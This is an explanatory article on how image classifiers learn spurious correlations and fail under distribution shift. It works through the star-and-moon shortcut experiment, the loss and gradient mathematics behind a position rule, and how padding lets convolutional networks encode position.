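# Spurious correlations in training data and why neural networks fail when the test distribution shifts

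## How an image classifier is trained and tested

A neural network can score perfectly on its training images by following a rule that its makers never intended, and then fail on images where that rule no longer works. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, every star was in the top right or bottom left, and every moon was in the top left or bottom right. The network learned to classify by position, and its answers were little better than chance once the shapes could appear anywhere.

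This failure needs no bug. It comes out of the standard procedure for training and testing a classifier.

### From pixels to a loss

A computer stores a greyscale image as a grid of numbers, each giving the brightness of one pixel. The star and moon pictures measure 200 by 200 pixels, so each is a list of 40,000 numbers. A colour picture of that size needs three such grids, for red, green and blue. We write x for an image's full list of numbers. Each training image also has a label y, the correct answer, which here is "star" or "moon".

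A classifier is a function that takes an image x and returns a probability for every possible label. *Deep Learning in Classical and Quantum Physics* (2025) gives the standard example of a function that maps a 28-by-28 image of a handwritten digit to ten probabilities that add up to one. A classifier for stars and moons returns two probabilities, and its answer is the label with the larger one. In a neural network, the function depends on many adjustable numbers called weights, written together as w. Training searches for values of w that make the function give the right answers on the training images.

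That search needs a measure of how wrong the current answers are. The usual one for classification is the cross-entropy loss. For a single image, it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. If the network assigns a picture of a star a probability of 0.99 for "star", the loss is about 0.01. At 0.5 it is 0.69, and at 0.01 it is 4.6, so a confident mistake costs far more than a hesitant one. Over a training set of N images, the loss is the average:

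L(w) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ; w)

Here p(yᵢ | xᵢ; w) is the probability that the network with weights w gives to the correct label of image i.

The loss formula has no term for how the network arrives at its probabilities. A network that responds to shape and a network that responds to position have the same loss if they output the same probabilities. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) make the more general point in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that, under a standard classification loss, properties of an image differ only in how well they correlate with the label.

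Gradient descent is the method that lowers the loss. It starts from random weights. At each step it computes the gradient, which gives for every weight the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly, and then moves every weight a little way in the opposite direction:

w ← w − η ∇L(w)

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. In practice, each step uses only a small random subset of the training images, called a mini-batch, and the method is then called stochastic gradient descent. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) lists refinements such as momentum and adaptive learning rates, which speed up the descent without changing the principle. The procedure makes small changes to the current weights that reduce the loss. When many settings of the weights would fit all the training images, the starting point and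 the path of the descent determine which one the network ends up with.

### Fully connected and convolutional networks

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. In a fully connected network, each unit multiplies every number from the previous layer by a separate weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a nonlinear function, often one that replaces negative sums with zero. A first layer of 1,024 units, the size that Geirhos and colleagues used, has about 41 million weights for a 200-by-200 image. A pixel in the top right and a pixel in the bottom left have separate weights. The design contains no information about which pixels are neighbours, so scrambling the pixels of every image in the same way would not make the task harder for such a network.

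A convolutional network slides filters, which are small grids of weights, over the image. At each position, a filter multiplies its weights by the pixels underneath and adds up the results. This produces a new grid, with high values wherever the image matches the filter's pattern. A 5 by 5 filter uses the same 25 weights at every position, however large the image is. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) identifies this sharing of weights as the main difference from a fully connected layer. Later layers apply filters to the grids from earlier layers, so that edges can combine into larger shapes. Some convolutional networks finish by averaging each grid to a single number, which preserves how strongly a pattern is present but discards most of the information about where it is.

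### The test set and the distribution behind it

A network with millions of weights can memorise its training images, so low training loss alone is weak evidence that it will classify new images correctly. Practitioners therefore hold back some of the data for testing.

In theory, the data source is described by a probability distribution, P(x, y), which gives the probability of each combination of image x and label y. In the training data for stars and moons, stars and moons each have probability one half, and a star in the top left has probability zero. Practitioners collect a dataset from P and split it at random into a training set and a test set. Only the training set affects the weights, so accuracy on the test set measures how well the network classifies images that are new to it.

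Because the split is random, the test examples are independent draws from the same distribution as the training examples, or i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed"). Geirhos and colleagues explain that this assumption holds when the same mechanisms generate and sample the data in both sets. Accuracy on an i.i.d. test set estimates accuracy on further data from P. It exposes a network that has only memorised its training images (overfitting), but not one that classifies by position, because the stars and moons are in the same quarters in the test images as in the training images.

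The data a classifier receives in use may come from a different distribution, Q(x, y), such as images from another hospital or camera. A test set drawn from such a distribution is called a shifted, out-of-distribution or o.o.d. test set. In the stars and moons example, Q keeps the two shapes and their labels but spreads their positions over the whole canvas. Statisticians would call this covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the relation between an input and its correct label does not. Under P, however, a star in the top left has probability zero, so the training data contain no labeled example of one. The experimenters know that such a picture should be labeled a star, but the training data do not determine this.

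### Features and spurious correlations

A feature is a property of the input that a network can use to predict the label. Ilyas and colleagues define it as any function f that turns an image into a number, such as a score for furriness. For a task with two labels, +1 and −1, they measure how useful a feature is by the average of y · f(x) over the data distribution, where x is an image and y is its label.

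In the star-and-moon task, let y be +1 for a star and −1 for a moon. Let the shape feature be +1 for a star shape and −1 for a moon shape, and let the position feature be +1 when the object is in the top right or bottom left quarter and −1 when it is in either of the other two. Under the training distribution P, the average of y times the feature is 1 for both features. Under Q, it stays 1 for shape but drops to 0 for position, because a star is now equally likely to be in either pair of quarters.

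This average measures predictivity, or how reliably a feature indicates the label. Predictivity is independent of availability, which is how easily a network can extract the feature from the pixels and use it.

The core feature is the one that defines the intended task, in this case shape. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) formally defines it as a feature that has the same value for two inputs exactly when they have the same label. Position also meets this definition within the training images, so the definition must apply to all the inputs that the task should cover.

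A spurious correlation is a statistical link between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but is not part of the intended task and may vanish elsewhere. Whether a feature is spurious therefore depends on the intended task. If Geirhos and colleagues had wanted a network that reports which pair of quarters an object is in, position would have been the core feature and shape the spurious one, even with the same images and labels. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) makes the same point about the well-known task of telling waterbirds from landbirds in photographs. The background is spurious if the task is to classify birds by their bodies, but relevant if it is to classify them by habitat.

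The survey also distinguishes spurious correlations that exist in the world from those that arise from the way people collect the data. Waterbirds are more often on water, so that correlation is of the first kind. If the waterbird photographs carried a photographer's signature and the landbird photographs did not, that correlation would be of the second kind. The positions of the stars and moons are also of the second kind, though the experimenters chose them on purpose. When a spurious correlation is imperfect, the examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label form the majority group, and the exceptions form the minority group.

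Statisticians use "spurious" differently, for any correlation that is not causal. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of tides and the brightness of the night. Both depend on the phase of the moon and neither causes the other, so statisticians would call the correlation spurious, but it is stable enough to predict the tide from the light. Machine-learning researchers would mostly not object to it. Of the 287 papers on spurious correlations that Bell and Wang examined, only 12 relied on a causal notion, while 126 objected to correlations that fail to carry over to new data and 104 to correlations irrelevant to the task (a paper could count more than once).

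Some stricter definitions exclude the star-and-moon example. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, require a spurious feature to carry information about the label, during training, that the core feature lacks. Shape already determines whether a picture shows a star, so position adds no information and would not qualify. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, require the spurious attribute to be non-predictive of the label and to occur with more than one label. According to the survey on shortcuts, this is too strict because even a correlation of exactly one can be spurious. The star-and-moon training set has such a correlation. The looser definition above covers both perfect and imperfect correlations.

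### Three definitions of a shortcut

A network takes a shortcut when its decision rule relies on a spurious correlation. Researchers disagree about exactly what makes a rule a shortcut, and Li and colleagues list three definitions in current use.

Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that does well on i.i.d. test data but badly when the distribution shifts.

Another definition is based on causes. Bellamy, Hernán and Beam (2022), in *A structural characterization of shortcut features for prediction*, ask whether the causal path that connects a feature with the outcome is the same in training and in use. Their example is a model that detects COVID-19 from chest X-rays taken at four hospitals. Some of the hospitals treat more COVID-19 patients than others, and each prints its own watermark on its X-rays, so the watermark helps to predict the disease. The path is absent at a fifth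 hospital that prints no watermark. By this account, a shortcut feature may even cause the outcome in the training setting, provided it no longer does in the new setting. Li and colleagues summarise the definition as a non-causal correlation with the label, which excludes this case. Bellamy and colleagues call their classification informal because they give no quantitative test for when a path stays the same.

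Ilyas and colleagues define "useful, non-robust features" as patterns that predict the label well but are easily manipulated. An adversary can reverse the link between such a pattern and the label by making very small changes to the pixels, often too small for a person to notice.

Position in the star-and-moon task is a shortcut by the standards of both Geirhos and colleagues and Bellamy and colleagues, because the experimenters linked position to shape in training and removed the link afterwards. The term "fragile" fits position less well, because a faint change to the pixel values does not move a star to another quarter of the picture. However, the way a network computes position could still be easy to disrupt.

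From here on, "shortcut" means what Geirhos and colleagues used it to mean, a decision rule based on a spurious correlation that works on data like the training data and fails when the correlation breaks. An experimenter can check for a shortcut by building a shifted test set and measuring the accuracy, whereas the causal definition requires expert knowledge of how the data came about. However, the result depends on the choice of Q. Bell and Wang criticize researchers for rarely saying which distributions a rule should work on, and they point out that no rule could work on all of them. In the stars and moons example, the choice is at least explicit, since Q contains the same shapes placed anywhere on the canvas.

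### Rats that smelled the paint

Psychologists who study animals met this problem well before deep learning, and they call it unintended cue learning. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that learned to find their way through a maze, apparently by small differences in the colour of its walls, even though a rat's retina supports crude colour vision at best. The rats were telling the paints apart by smell, and the supposed colour discrimination disappeared when the researchers controlled for odour. In that experiment, colour was the core feature, smell was the spurious one, and the odour control served as a shifted test set. The story is an anecdote, for which Geirhos and colleagues cite a personal communication from Nicholas Rawlins in the early 1990s, confirmed by email in 2019.

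## The star-and-moon experiment

### Design and results

Geirhos and colleagues drew one shape, a star or a moon, on each 200-by-200-pixel canvas. Their training set held 2,000 stars and 2,000 moons. They placed each star at a random spot in the top right or bottom left quarter, and each moon at a random spot in the top left or bottom right. About half of the stars and half of the moons were therefore in the upper half of the canvas, and about half of each were on the left. A network that classifies by position has to combine height with left-right position, because neither alone predicts the shape.

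For the test, the experimenters generated 1,000 images of stars and 1,000 of moons. They changed only the position of the shapes, which could now appear anywhere on the canvas.

The two networks trained on the same images with the same settings. Each used cross-entropy loss and ran for five epochs in mini-batches of 100 images, with 40 updates per epoch and 200 in all. The optimiser was Adam, a variant of stochastic gradient descent that rescales each weight's step according to the size of its recent gradients, so that a step is usually no larger than the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.00001, 200 updates move a weight by roughly 0.002 at most, so both networks fitted the training set without any weight changing much.

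| | Fully connected network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | three of 1,024 units, then two outputs | three of 128 filters (5 by 5), then an average over all positions and two outputs |
| Weights, from the layer sizes | about 43 million | about 820,000 |
| Accuracy in training | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy with random positions | 51.0% | 100% |

According to Geirhos and colleagues, the fully connected network also did well on the i.i.d. test, which used new images that kept the training arrangement. Their appendix gives no number for this test and only one result per network, with no measure of variation across repeated runs.

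### The rules that fit the training images

At least three rules classify every training image correctly. One uses shape, another uses position, and a third counts white pixels, which works because the moons are smaller than the stars. A network could also combine these rules, for instance by majority vote, so there are many more.

Geirhos and colleagues sort such rules into nested classes. The widest class contains every possible rule, and most are useless. Their example is a rule that labels an image "star" whenever it contains a white pixel. It labels every moon a star and is right half the time.

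Some rules in that class fit the training set, and some of those fit nothing else. A lookup table of the 4,000 training images would score 100% in training but give no sensible answer for a new image, which is an extreme case of overfitting.

A smaller class of rules, including shape, pixel counting and position, also passes an i.i.d. test. The innermost class contains the intended rule, shape, which still works when the experimenters move or resize the objects. Pixel counting and position fall outside that class and are shortcuts.

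A rule can pass an i.i.d. test if it is approximately right on the inputs that make up most of the distribution's probability, so its answer for a star in the top left doesn't affect its score. A shortcut and the intended rule therefore differ only on images that the training distribution rarely or never produces. Finding all the shortcuts also takes more than one kind of shifted test, because moving the shapes breaks the position rule but not the counting rule, and resizing them does the reverse.

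### What an accuracy of 51.0% means

The fully connected network was probably not guessing, although Geirhos and colleagues describe its performance as "random guessing". Its accuracy was at chance level, which is about 50% with two labels.

About half of the randomised images match the training arrangement by luck, with a star in one of the star quarters or a moon in one of the moon quarters. In the other half, the object is in a quarter where the training images only ever showed the other shape. Let a be the network's accuracy on the matching images and b its accuracy on the conflicting ones. Then

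0.51 ≈ ½a + ½b

If a is close to 1, b is about 0.02. The network classified 1,020 of the 2,000 images correctly. If about 1,000 of those were matching images, it got only about 20 of the 1,000 conflicting images right. It would then be systematically wrong on the conflicting images, and reversing its answers to them would make about 98% of them correct.

This is an inference, because Geirhos and colleagues do not report the two halves separately. It assumes that a is near 1, which fits the perfect training accuracy and their remark about new images with the old arrangement. If a were 0.9, b would be 0.12, and if the network were guessing at random, both would be near 0.5. The 2% figure is also imprecise. With random positions, the number of matching images in a test set of 2,000 has a standard deviation of about 22, so a network that relied only on position could easily score 51.0% while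 getting every conflicting image wrong.

Shapes that cross a midline complicate the split. A star near the centre of the canvas may lie partly in a star quarter and partly in a moon quarter, so it neither matches nor conflicts. The appendix does not give the size of the shapes, but such images were probably common. If each shape is 40 pixels wide and high and always fits on the canvas, its centre has a range of 160 pixels in each direction, and the shape crosses a midline when its centre is in the middle 40. The probability that it avoids both midlines is (120/160)², or about 0.56, so about 44% of the test images would have a shape crossing at least one.

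These images barely affect the overall score. A star and a moon are about equally likely at any spot in the test, so every rule that depends on position alone scores about 50%, wherever its boundaries are. But the images make the estimate of b less exact. If the network gets half of the crossing shapes right and all of the matching ones, b is 0.036 instead of 0.02.

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) state the general result in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*. In their setup, several cues such as colour, shape and size each perfectly predict one of L labels during training, and the test images contain every combination of cues equally often. A network that follows one cue perfectly must then score exactly 1/L, which is chance level, when graded by any other cue. In their experiments with three labels, fully connected networks trained on images of simple coloured shapes scored near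 100% when graded by colour and about 33.3% when graded by shape, size or orientation.

There is also direct evidence that networks err consistently when their cue is misleading. Jarvers and Neumann (2024), in *Teaching deep networks to see shape*, trained networks on images of simple objects in which shape and a second feature, either colour or texture, both predicted the label. When they removed the colour or texture cue, standard image classifiers scored about 50%. When they made it point to the wrong class, the same classifiers scored close to 0%. Apart from shapes that cross a midline, every image in the randomised star-and-moon set has a cue that either matches or conflicts with its label, and accuracies near 100% and 0% average out to about 50%.

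The average loss on the test set could also have helped to tell guessing from systematic error, but Geirhos and colleagues report only accuracies. A network that gives both labels a probability of 0.5 has an average loss of 0.69, whereas one that gives its chosen label a probability of 0.99 and is right half the time has an average loss of 2.3.

### What the randomised test leaves undecided

Of the three rules, only position is compatible with the fully connected network's test score of 51.0%. The test images had the same two shapes at the same sizes as the training images, so classifying by shape or by pixel count would have scored 100%.

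The test does not show that this network could have learned shape. Training the same network on stars and moons in random positions from the start would help answer that, but the appendix reports no such control. The result might well be poor. Jarvers and Neumann trained a fully connected network on grey objects that differed only in shape, and it reached 55.4% on horizontal against vertical rectangles and 51.9% on L-shapes against T-shapes. Their images were much smaller and had backgrounds of varying brightness, so the numbers do not carry over directly. Still, it is unclear whether the star-and-moon network ever had a realistic chance of learning a shape rule.

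A unit with the same weight for every pixel computes the total brightness, which amounts to counting pixels, and a threshold on that total separates stars from moons. The fully connected network could therefore represent at least one rule that would have passed the randomised test, but it learned to classify by position instead.

The convolutional network scored 100%, so it can't have relied on position, but it could have counted white pixels. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a test with random object sizes would expose such a rule, but they randomised only position. Counting is also easy for this design, because the last step before the output averages each filter's responses over the whole canvas, and an image's average brightness is its white-pixel count divided by 40,000.

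Scimeca and colleagues give some reason to take this possibility seriously. When they left colour out of the predictive cues, their networks relied more on size than on shape. They also tested one family of convolutional networks at different widths, and the smallest network that could fit the size labels had about 4,600 parameters, compared with about 17,600 for shape. Their images and networks differed from those in the star-and-moon experiment, so these results do not show which cue the star-and-moon network used. They do mean that a perfect score is weak evidence that a network used shape when it could also have used size.

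Even if the convolutional network passed a test with random sizes, it might not use shape as a person would. Its filters cover 5 by 5 pixels and move two pixels at a time, so after three layers each unit responds to a patch of 29 by 29 pixels. Because the network then averages these responses over the canvas, it could recognise a star by its sharp points without registering their arrangement. Jarvers and Neumann describe how a network with a single convolutional layer could similarly tell horizontal rectangles from vertical ones by comparing total horizontal and vertical contrast, without representing the rectangle as a whole. Whether such a rule counts as using shape depends on which other images it should handle, such as a moon with a jagged edge.

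Geirhos and colleagues also say in a footnote that a convolutional network cannot take the position shortcut "by design". This general claim is too strong. Their result shows only that this network did not take the shortcut, and Kayhan and van Gemert found in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs* (2020) that even a one-layer convolutional network can use the borders of an image to work out where an object is.

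### Why the training data cannot settle which rule is intended

Geirhos and colleagues argue that no network could infer from the training data that shape was the intended rule. A researcher who wanted to sort the images by position would have used the same images and labels, so the loss and gradients would have been the same. More images from the same distribution would not show which rule was intended.

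Scimeca and colleagues express the same point in terms of weights. Of all the weight settings that fit the training set, some solve the shape task on every combination of cues, and others solve the colour task on every combination. No setting does both, because the two tasks require different labels for some of the combinations missing from training. In the star-and-moon case, a few labelled stars in the top left would rule out classifying by position.

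The idea that shape is the right answer comes from people. Geirhos and colleagues say that which rule is intended is "in the eye of the beholder", and that humans typically classify objects like these by shape. They do not report testing people on the stars and moons, but Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022) ran a comparable experiment in *Feature blindness*. Their participants learned to sort unfamiliar objects, made of coloured patches, into five categories. In one task, the overall shape and the location of a single coloured patch each predicted the category perfectly. The 25 participants relied on shape, and when only the patch predicted the category, they scored about 20%, the level expected by chance. A convolutional network previously trained on ordinary photographs relied more on the patch.

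People did not always prefer shape, however. When the alternative cue was the colour of the whole object, 12 participants relied on shape and 13 on colour. The average over all 25 suggested that people used a mixture of both, another case in which a middling score hid two consistent rules. None of these experiments used the position of the whole object as a cue, and position might be as conspicuous to people as overall colour. Someone who saw only the 4,000 training images, with no hint about the purpose, might reasonably notice the quarters first.

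*Shortcuts*, an article in the online magazine The Gradient by three of the researchers behind the experiment, concludes that there is no reason to expect the network to prefer either location or shape, since both are valid solutions. That is right if we consider only the training data, but it is wrong as a prediction about actual networks, which have consistent preferences. Scimeca and colleagues trained three quite different architectures, each from ten random starting points, on cues that predicted the label equally well. In their images of simple shapes, the networks strongly preferred colour whenever it was one of the cues. The star-and-moon experiment is a smaller example. Its two networks had the same images, labels, loss function and optimiser settings, but only one learned to classify by position, so the difference must come from how the networks are built.

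## Why position is an easy rule for a network to learn

### An exclusive-or that becomes linear in pixels

The position rule looks harder to learn than it is because it is an exclusive-or problem, the textbook example of a task that no linear rule can solve. Let u be +1 when the object is in the right half of the canvas and −1 when it is in the left half, and let v be +1 for the top half and −1 for the bottom half. For stars, u and v have the same sign, and for moons they have opposite signs.

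A linear rule computes a·u + b·v + c and answers "star" when the result is positive. Stars in the top right require a + b + c > 0, and stars in the bottom left require −a − b + c > 0. Adding these inequalities gives c > 0. The two moon quarters give c < 0 in the same way, so no choice of a, b and c works.

A network does not receive u and v, however. It receives 40,000 pixel values, and every pixel belongs to a fixed quarter. Let a white pixel have the value 1 and a black one 0. Now give weight +1 to every pixel in the two star quarters and weight −1 to every pixel in the two moon quarters, and add up the weighted pixels:

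s(x) = (white pixels in the star quarters) − (white pixels in the moon quarters)

The value of s is the star's area for a star in either of its quarters, and minus the moon's area for a moon in either of its quarters. A threshold at zero classifies every training image correctly, so a single linear unit with no hidden layers can implement the rule.

The exclusive-or disappears because each weight indicates which class one location favors, and the classifier adds up the weights at the object's white pixels. The rule would also be linear for a chessboard of star squares and moon squares, provided each square was big enough to hold a shape.

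### The first gradient step

Gradient descent finds this map at once, at least in a linear classifier. Take one with score s = w·x + c, which gives the label "star" the probability 1/(1 + e^(−s)). With y = +1 for a star and −1 for a moon, the cross-entropy loss on one image is log(1 + e^(−ys)), and its gradient with respect to the weights is

−y x / (1 + e^(ys))

If all weights start at zero, every score is zero and the gradient for each image is −½ y x. Half of the training images are stars, so averaging over all of them gives

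∇L = −¼ (mean star image − mean moon image)

The first step moves the weights in the direction opposite to the gradient, so they become η/4 × (mean star image − mean moon image). The threshold c stays at zero because the two classes are the same size.

Suppose, for illustration, that a star has 1,200 white pixels and a moon has 900. The two star quarters contain 20,000 pixels, so each pixel there is white in 6% of star images on average and in no moon images. Each pixel in the moon quarters is white in 4.5% of moon images on average and in no star images. Averaging 2,000 stars in different places blurs their outlines into grey patches. Subtracting the mean moon image from the mean star image therefore gives a map of positions, with values of about +0.06 in the star quarters and −0.045 in the moon quarters.

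After this one step, the classifier gets every training image right, provided each shape lies wholly inside its quarter. Every star's score is positive because no weight in the star quarters is negative and each star contributed to the mean. By the same argument, every moon's score is negative. The classifier gets images that conflict with the training arrangement wrong. Without the factor η/4, a star in a moon quarter scores about 1,200 × (−0.045) = −54, and a moon in a star quarter scores about 900 × 0.06 = +54. This matches the systematic errors inferred earlier from the fully connected network's 51.0%.

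The map also contains a little pixel counting. Its values, +0.06 and −0.045, are the sum of a position part of ±0.0525 and a constant 0.0075 on every pixel, and the constant adds up white pixels wherever they are. The position part is seven times as large as the constant. With Adam, the optimiser that Geirhos and colleagues used, the counting part disappears in the first step. That step changes each weight by about the learning rate, η, whatever the size of its gradient, so starting from zero it would produce the position rule alone, with +η throughout the star quarters and −η throughout the moon quarters.

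If the shapes had appeared anywhere on the canvas during training, the mean star image would have been about 0.03 at every pixel and the mean moon image about 0.0225. The first gradient step would then have produced a network that counts lit pixels. Shape has little effect on the first step in either case.

### Comparing margins

Position and pixel counting are both linear rules that fit the training set, so we can compare them by their margins. A rule's margin is the distance from its decision boundary to the nearest training image, where each image is a point in a space with 40,000 dimensions. To compute it, we divide the distance between that image's score and the threshold by the length of the weight vector, √(Σ wᵢ²). Both rules have 40,000 weights of size 1, so the length is 200 for each.

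| | Position | Pixel counting |
|---|---|---|
| Score of a star | +1,200 | 1,200 |
| Score of a moon | −900 | 900 |
| Threshold midway between them | 150 | 1,050 |
| Distance of each class from the threshold | 1,050 | 150 |
| Margin (distance divided by 200) | 5.25 | 0.75 |

The position rule's margin is (1,200 + 900)/(1,200 − 900) = 7 times the counting rule's. The position rule adds the two areas because the shapes fall on weights of opposite sign, while the counting rule uses their difference. The factor of 7 depends on the invented areas. It would be 3 if the moon had half the star's area, and counting would not work if the areas were equal. But the sum of any two areas is larger than their difference, so position has the wider margin.

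A wide margin lets a network reach a low loss with smaller weights. An example's score must be about 4.6 away from the threshold for the correct label to get a probability of 0.99. Reaching that distance on every example takes a weight vector of length 0.88 for the position rule and 6.1 for counting.

Counting is also harder to learn because it needs a high threshold. Training could move each weight in the star-and-moon networks by only about 0.002. A linear classifier with +0.002 on the star quarters and −0.002 on the moon quarters scores stars +2.4 and moons −1.8, so a threshold of zero separates them. With +0.002 on every pixel, stars score +2.4 and moons +1.8, so the classifier would need a threshold of about 2.1. But the threshold is also a single adjustable number, so training could have moved it by only about 0.002. A network with hidden layers can produce a threshold in other ways,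 so this difficulty probably matters less for it.

### What a shape rule needs

No linear rule can recognise a shape wherever it appears. Suppose that a shape leaving the canvas on one side re-enters on the other, and that a star slides through all 40,000 positions. Each of its white pixels is multiplied by every weight exactly once, so the star's average score is its area times the average weight. The same holds for the moon. If the two shapes had equal areas, their average scores would be equal, and no threshold could separate all the stars from all the moons. If the areas differ, only that difference separates the averages, and no linear rule can have a wider margin than pixel counting. On a real canvas, where shapes do not wrap around, the edges change this slightly.

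A network that uses shape therefore needs nonlinear units. One unit could detect a star at a particular spot if it had positive weights on the pixels that the star would make white, negative weights on the pixels around them, and a threshold high enough that only a good match produces a response. It would perhaps also detect a star a few pixels to either side. To detect stars anywhere, the network needs many such units spread over the canvas.

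In the first layer of a fully connected network, the gradient for a weight is proportional to the value of its pixel, so it is zero whenever that pixel is black. No training image has a star in the top left quarter, so the weights attached to that quarter change only when a moon is there. Whatever the network learns about the outline of a star in the top right stays in the weights for that quarter.

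The derivation for a linear classifier is still a good guide to the network that Geirhos and colleagues trained, but it does not apply exactly because that network had three hidden layers and presumably started from small random weights. The gradient for each first-layer unit is again a sum of star images and moon images with opposite signs, but each image now counts more or less depending on whether the unit is active and how strongly it affects the output. Each unit's gradient is therefore a patchy version of the same position map. Small weight changes are enough, because a shift of 0.002 in each weight under a 1,200-pixel star changes the unit's sum by 2.4.

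A network can be able to represent a rule and still fail to learn it. *Computational Separation Between Convolutional and Fully-Connected Networks* (Malach, 2020) gives theoretical support for this. It describes a class of problems that convolutional networks solve efficiently by gradient descent but that are hard for fully connected networks of any polynomial size to learn. Fully connected networks can express the same functions, so the convolutional networks' advantage is in learning them. However, these problems depend on local patterns in the input, so the theorem does not directly cover stars and moons.

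### How convolution removes position

A convolutional layer uses the same filters everywhere, so when a star moves, the layer's responses to it move too but are otherwise unchanged. This property is called equivariance. The star-and-moon network then averages each filter's responses over the whole canvas. These averages are invariant to position, so a star in the top right produces the same 128 averages as a star in the top left. The output layer receives only these averages, so it cannot apply a position rule.

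Weight sharing also changes training. The gradient for a filter weight sums contributions from every location, so a star in the top right trains the same weights that later process a star in the top left. The gap in the training data does much less harm because the network has no separate weights for the top left that could go untrained.

Without the averaging, a convolutional network can still learn position even though it shares weights. Kayhan and van Gemert point out that older convolutional designs such as AlexNet and VGG pass their last grids to fully connected layers, which have a separate weight for every location. Such a network could learn a map of the star and moon quarters much as a fully connected network does.

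The invariance is also only approximate. Each of the three layers moves its filters two positions at a time, so the last grid samples the canvas only every eight pixels. Moving a star by eight pixels shifts its responses by one cell, but moving it by three changes their values. This is harmless in the star-and-moon task because each alignment between shape and grid is about equally common in all four quarters. The edges of the canvas are a more serious problem.

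### How borders reveal position

At the edge of an image, part of a filter would extend past the border. Designers can either keep the filter inside the image or surround the image with zeros, which is called zero padding. The usual amount of padding keeps the output grid the same size as the input. A full convolution adds more, so that the filter is applied at every position where it overlaps the image by at least one pixel.

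Kayhan and van Gemert count how many of a filter's weights each pixel meets under these schemes. Their formulas give the following numbers for a 5 by 5 filter that moves one pixel at a time:

| Border handling | Rows of zeros on each side | Filter weights that meet a corner pixel |
|---|---|---|
| No padding | 0 | 1 of 25 |
| Usual zero padding | 2 | 9 of 25 |
| Full convolution | 4 | 25 of 25 |

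A pixel in the middle of the image is multiplied by all 25 of the filter's weights, whatever the padding. With no padding or the usual padding, a pixel near the edge is multiplied by fewer of them, so an object there produces fewer responses than the same object in the middle.

A convolutional network can use the edge of an image to detect position. For example, a filter with a single nonzero weight can copy each pixel one place to the left. If the image has one white pixel, the largest output value is 0 when that pixel is in the leftmost column, because its copy falls off the grid, and 1 when it is anywhere else. Kayhan and van Gemert showed that training finds such filters. They placed identical patches in the top left or bottom right of an image, and a network with one 5 by 5 filter, zero padding and a global maximum at the end classified the two locations perfectly.

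In deeper networks, the effect reaches further from the edge because each unit depends on a larger part of the image. In another test, Kayhan and van Gemert put shrunken photographs in the top left or bottom right of a black square and added an increasingly wide black border. ResNet-18, a standard network with 18 layers, could still distinguish the two locations with a border of 128 pixels. In an ordinary 224-pixel photograph, no point is more than 112 pixels from an edge. BagNet-33, a network whose units each cover only 33 by 33 pixels, could distinguish the locations only when they were close to the edge.

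Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, tested whether networks trained to classify ordinary photographs encode position. They froze each network and trained a small convolutional reader to predict each location's horizontal position from the network's internal grids. The rank correlation between the predicted and true coordinates was 0.74 for VGG16 and 0.93 for ResNet-152, compared with 0.01 for a reader that worked directly on the pixels. Removing the zero padding from VGG16 lowered its score to 0.38. Part of that fall may come from disturbing a network that had trained with padding, but adding padding to the reader that worked on pixels raised its score from 0.01 to 0.27, which also supports the conclusion that padding provides position information.

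The two studies seem to disagree about padding. Islam and colleagues treat it as the source of position information, whereas Kayhan and van Gemert find that networks without padding are the most sensitive to location. This is probably because they measured different things. Islam and colleagues tested whether the response at each place in a grid indicates its coordinates, even when the image is blank. Without padding, a blank image produces the same response everywhere, so nothing marks the edge. Kayhan and van Gemert tested whether the response to an object depends on its location, which it does without padding because an object at the edge loses the most responses.

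The word "padding" also causes confusion in the theory because it can refer to different amounts. In *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks with Zero-Padding*, Han, Liu and colleagues (2023) prove that zero padding makes a convolutional network equivariant. This sounds like the opposite of what Islam and colleagues found, but Han, Liu and colleagues use the larger amount of padding in a full convolution. They also prove that a convolution with no padding can fail to be equivariant at the edges.

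### The Red-Green experiment

Kayhan and van Gemert then tested whether convolutional networks rely on position when a different rule defines the task. Each image was a black square of 32 by 32 pixels containing a red block and a green block, each 4 by 4 pixels. The red block was to the left of the green block in the first class and to the right of it in the second. The blocks' vertical position was irrelevant to the task, but in the training images they were always near the top in the first class, about 8 pixels from the edge on average, and equally close to the bottom in the second.

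One test set kept this arrangement. The other contained the same images with the heights swapped, so that the first class was at the bottom and the second at the top. The network had four convolutional layers followed by a global maximum, and it trained on 2,000 images. Kayhan and van Gemert repeated each run ten times with different starting weights and obtained these average accuracies:

| Border handling | Same positions as in training | Swapped positions |
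|---|---|---|
| No padding | 100.0% | 0.2% |
| Usual zero padding | 99.8% | 8.4% |
| Circular padding | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| Full convolution | 89.7% | 89.7% |

With no padding, the network got almost every swapped image wrong, so it had classified by height and ignored the order of the colours. Zero padding helped very little. These networks had shared filters and global pooling, which should have removed information about position, but they still learned the position shortcut.

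With full convolution, the networks could not use the shortcut, and their accuracy was the same on both test sets. It was ten percentage points lower than the accuracy of networks that used the shortcut on images arranged as in training, so the order of the colours was evidently harder to learn than the height. The networks that used the wrong rule would have scored higher on an ordinary i.i.d. test.

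Circular padding fills the space beyond each edge with pixels from the opposite edge. It also made the network insensitive to height, but it reduced performance more. Kayhan and van Gemert attribute the larger drop to the new content that wrapping introduces. A likely problem in this task is that, on a canvas that wraps around, a red block to the left of a green one is also to its right.

### Why the star-and-moon network did not use the borders

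The convolutional star-and-moon network avoided the position shortcut, but the Red-Green networks with no padding or the usual padding failed almost completely. The results probably differ because of how much of the image each unit covers and which position rule was in the data.

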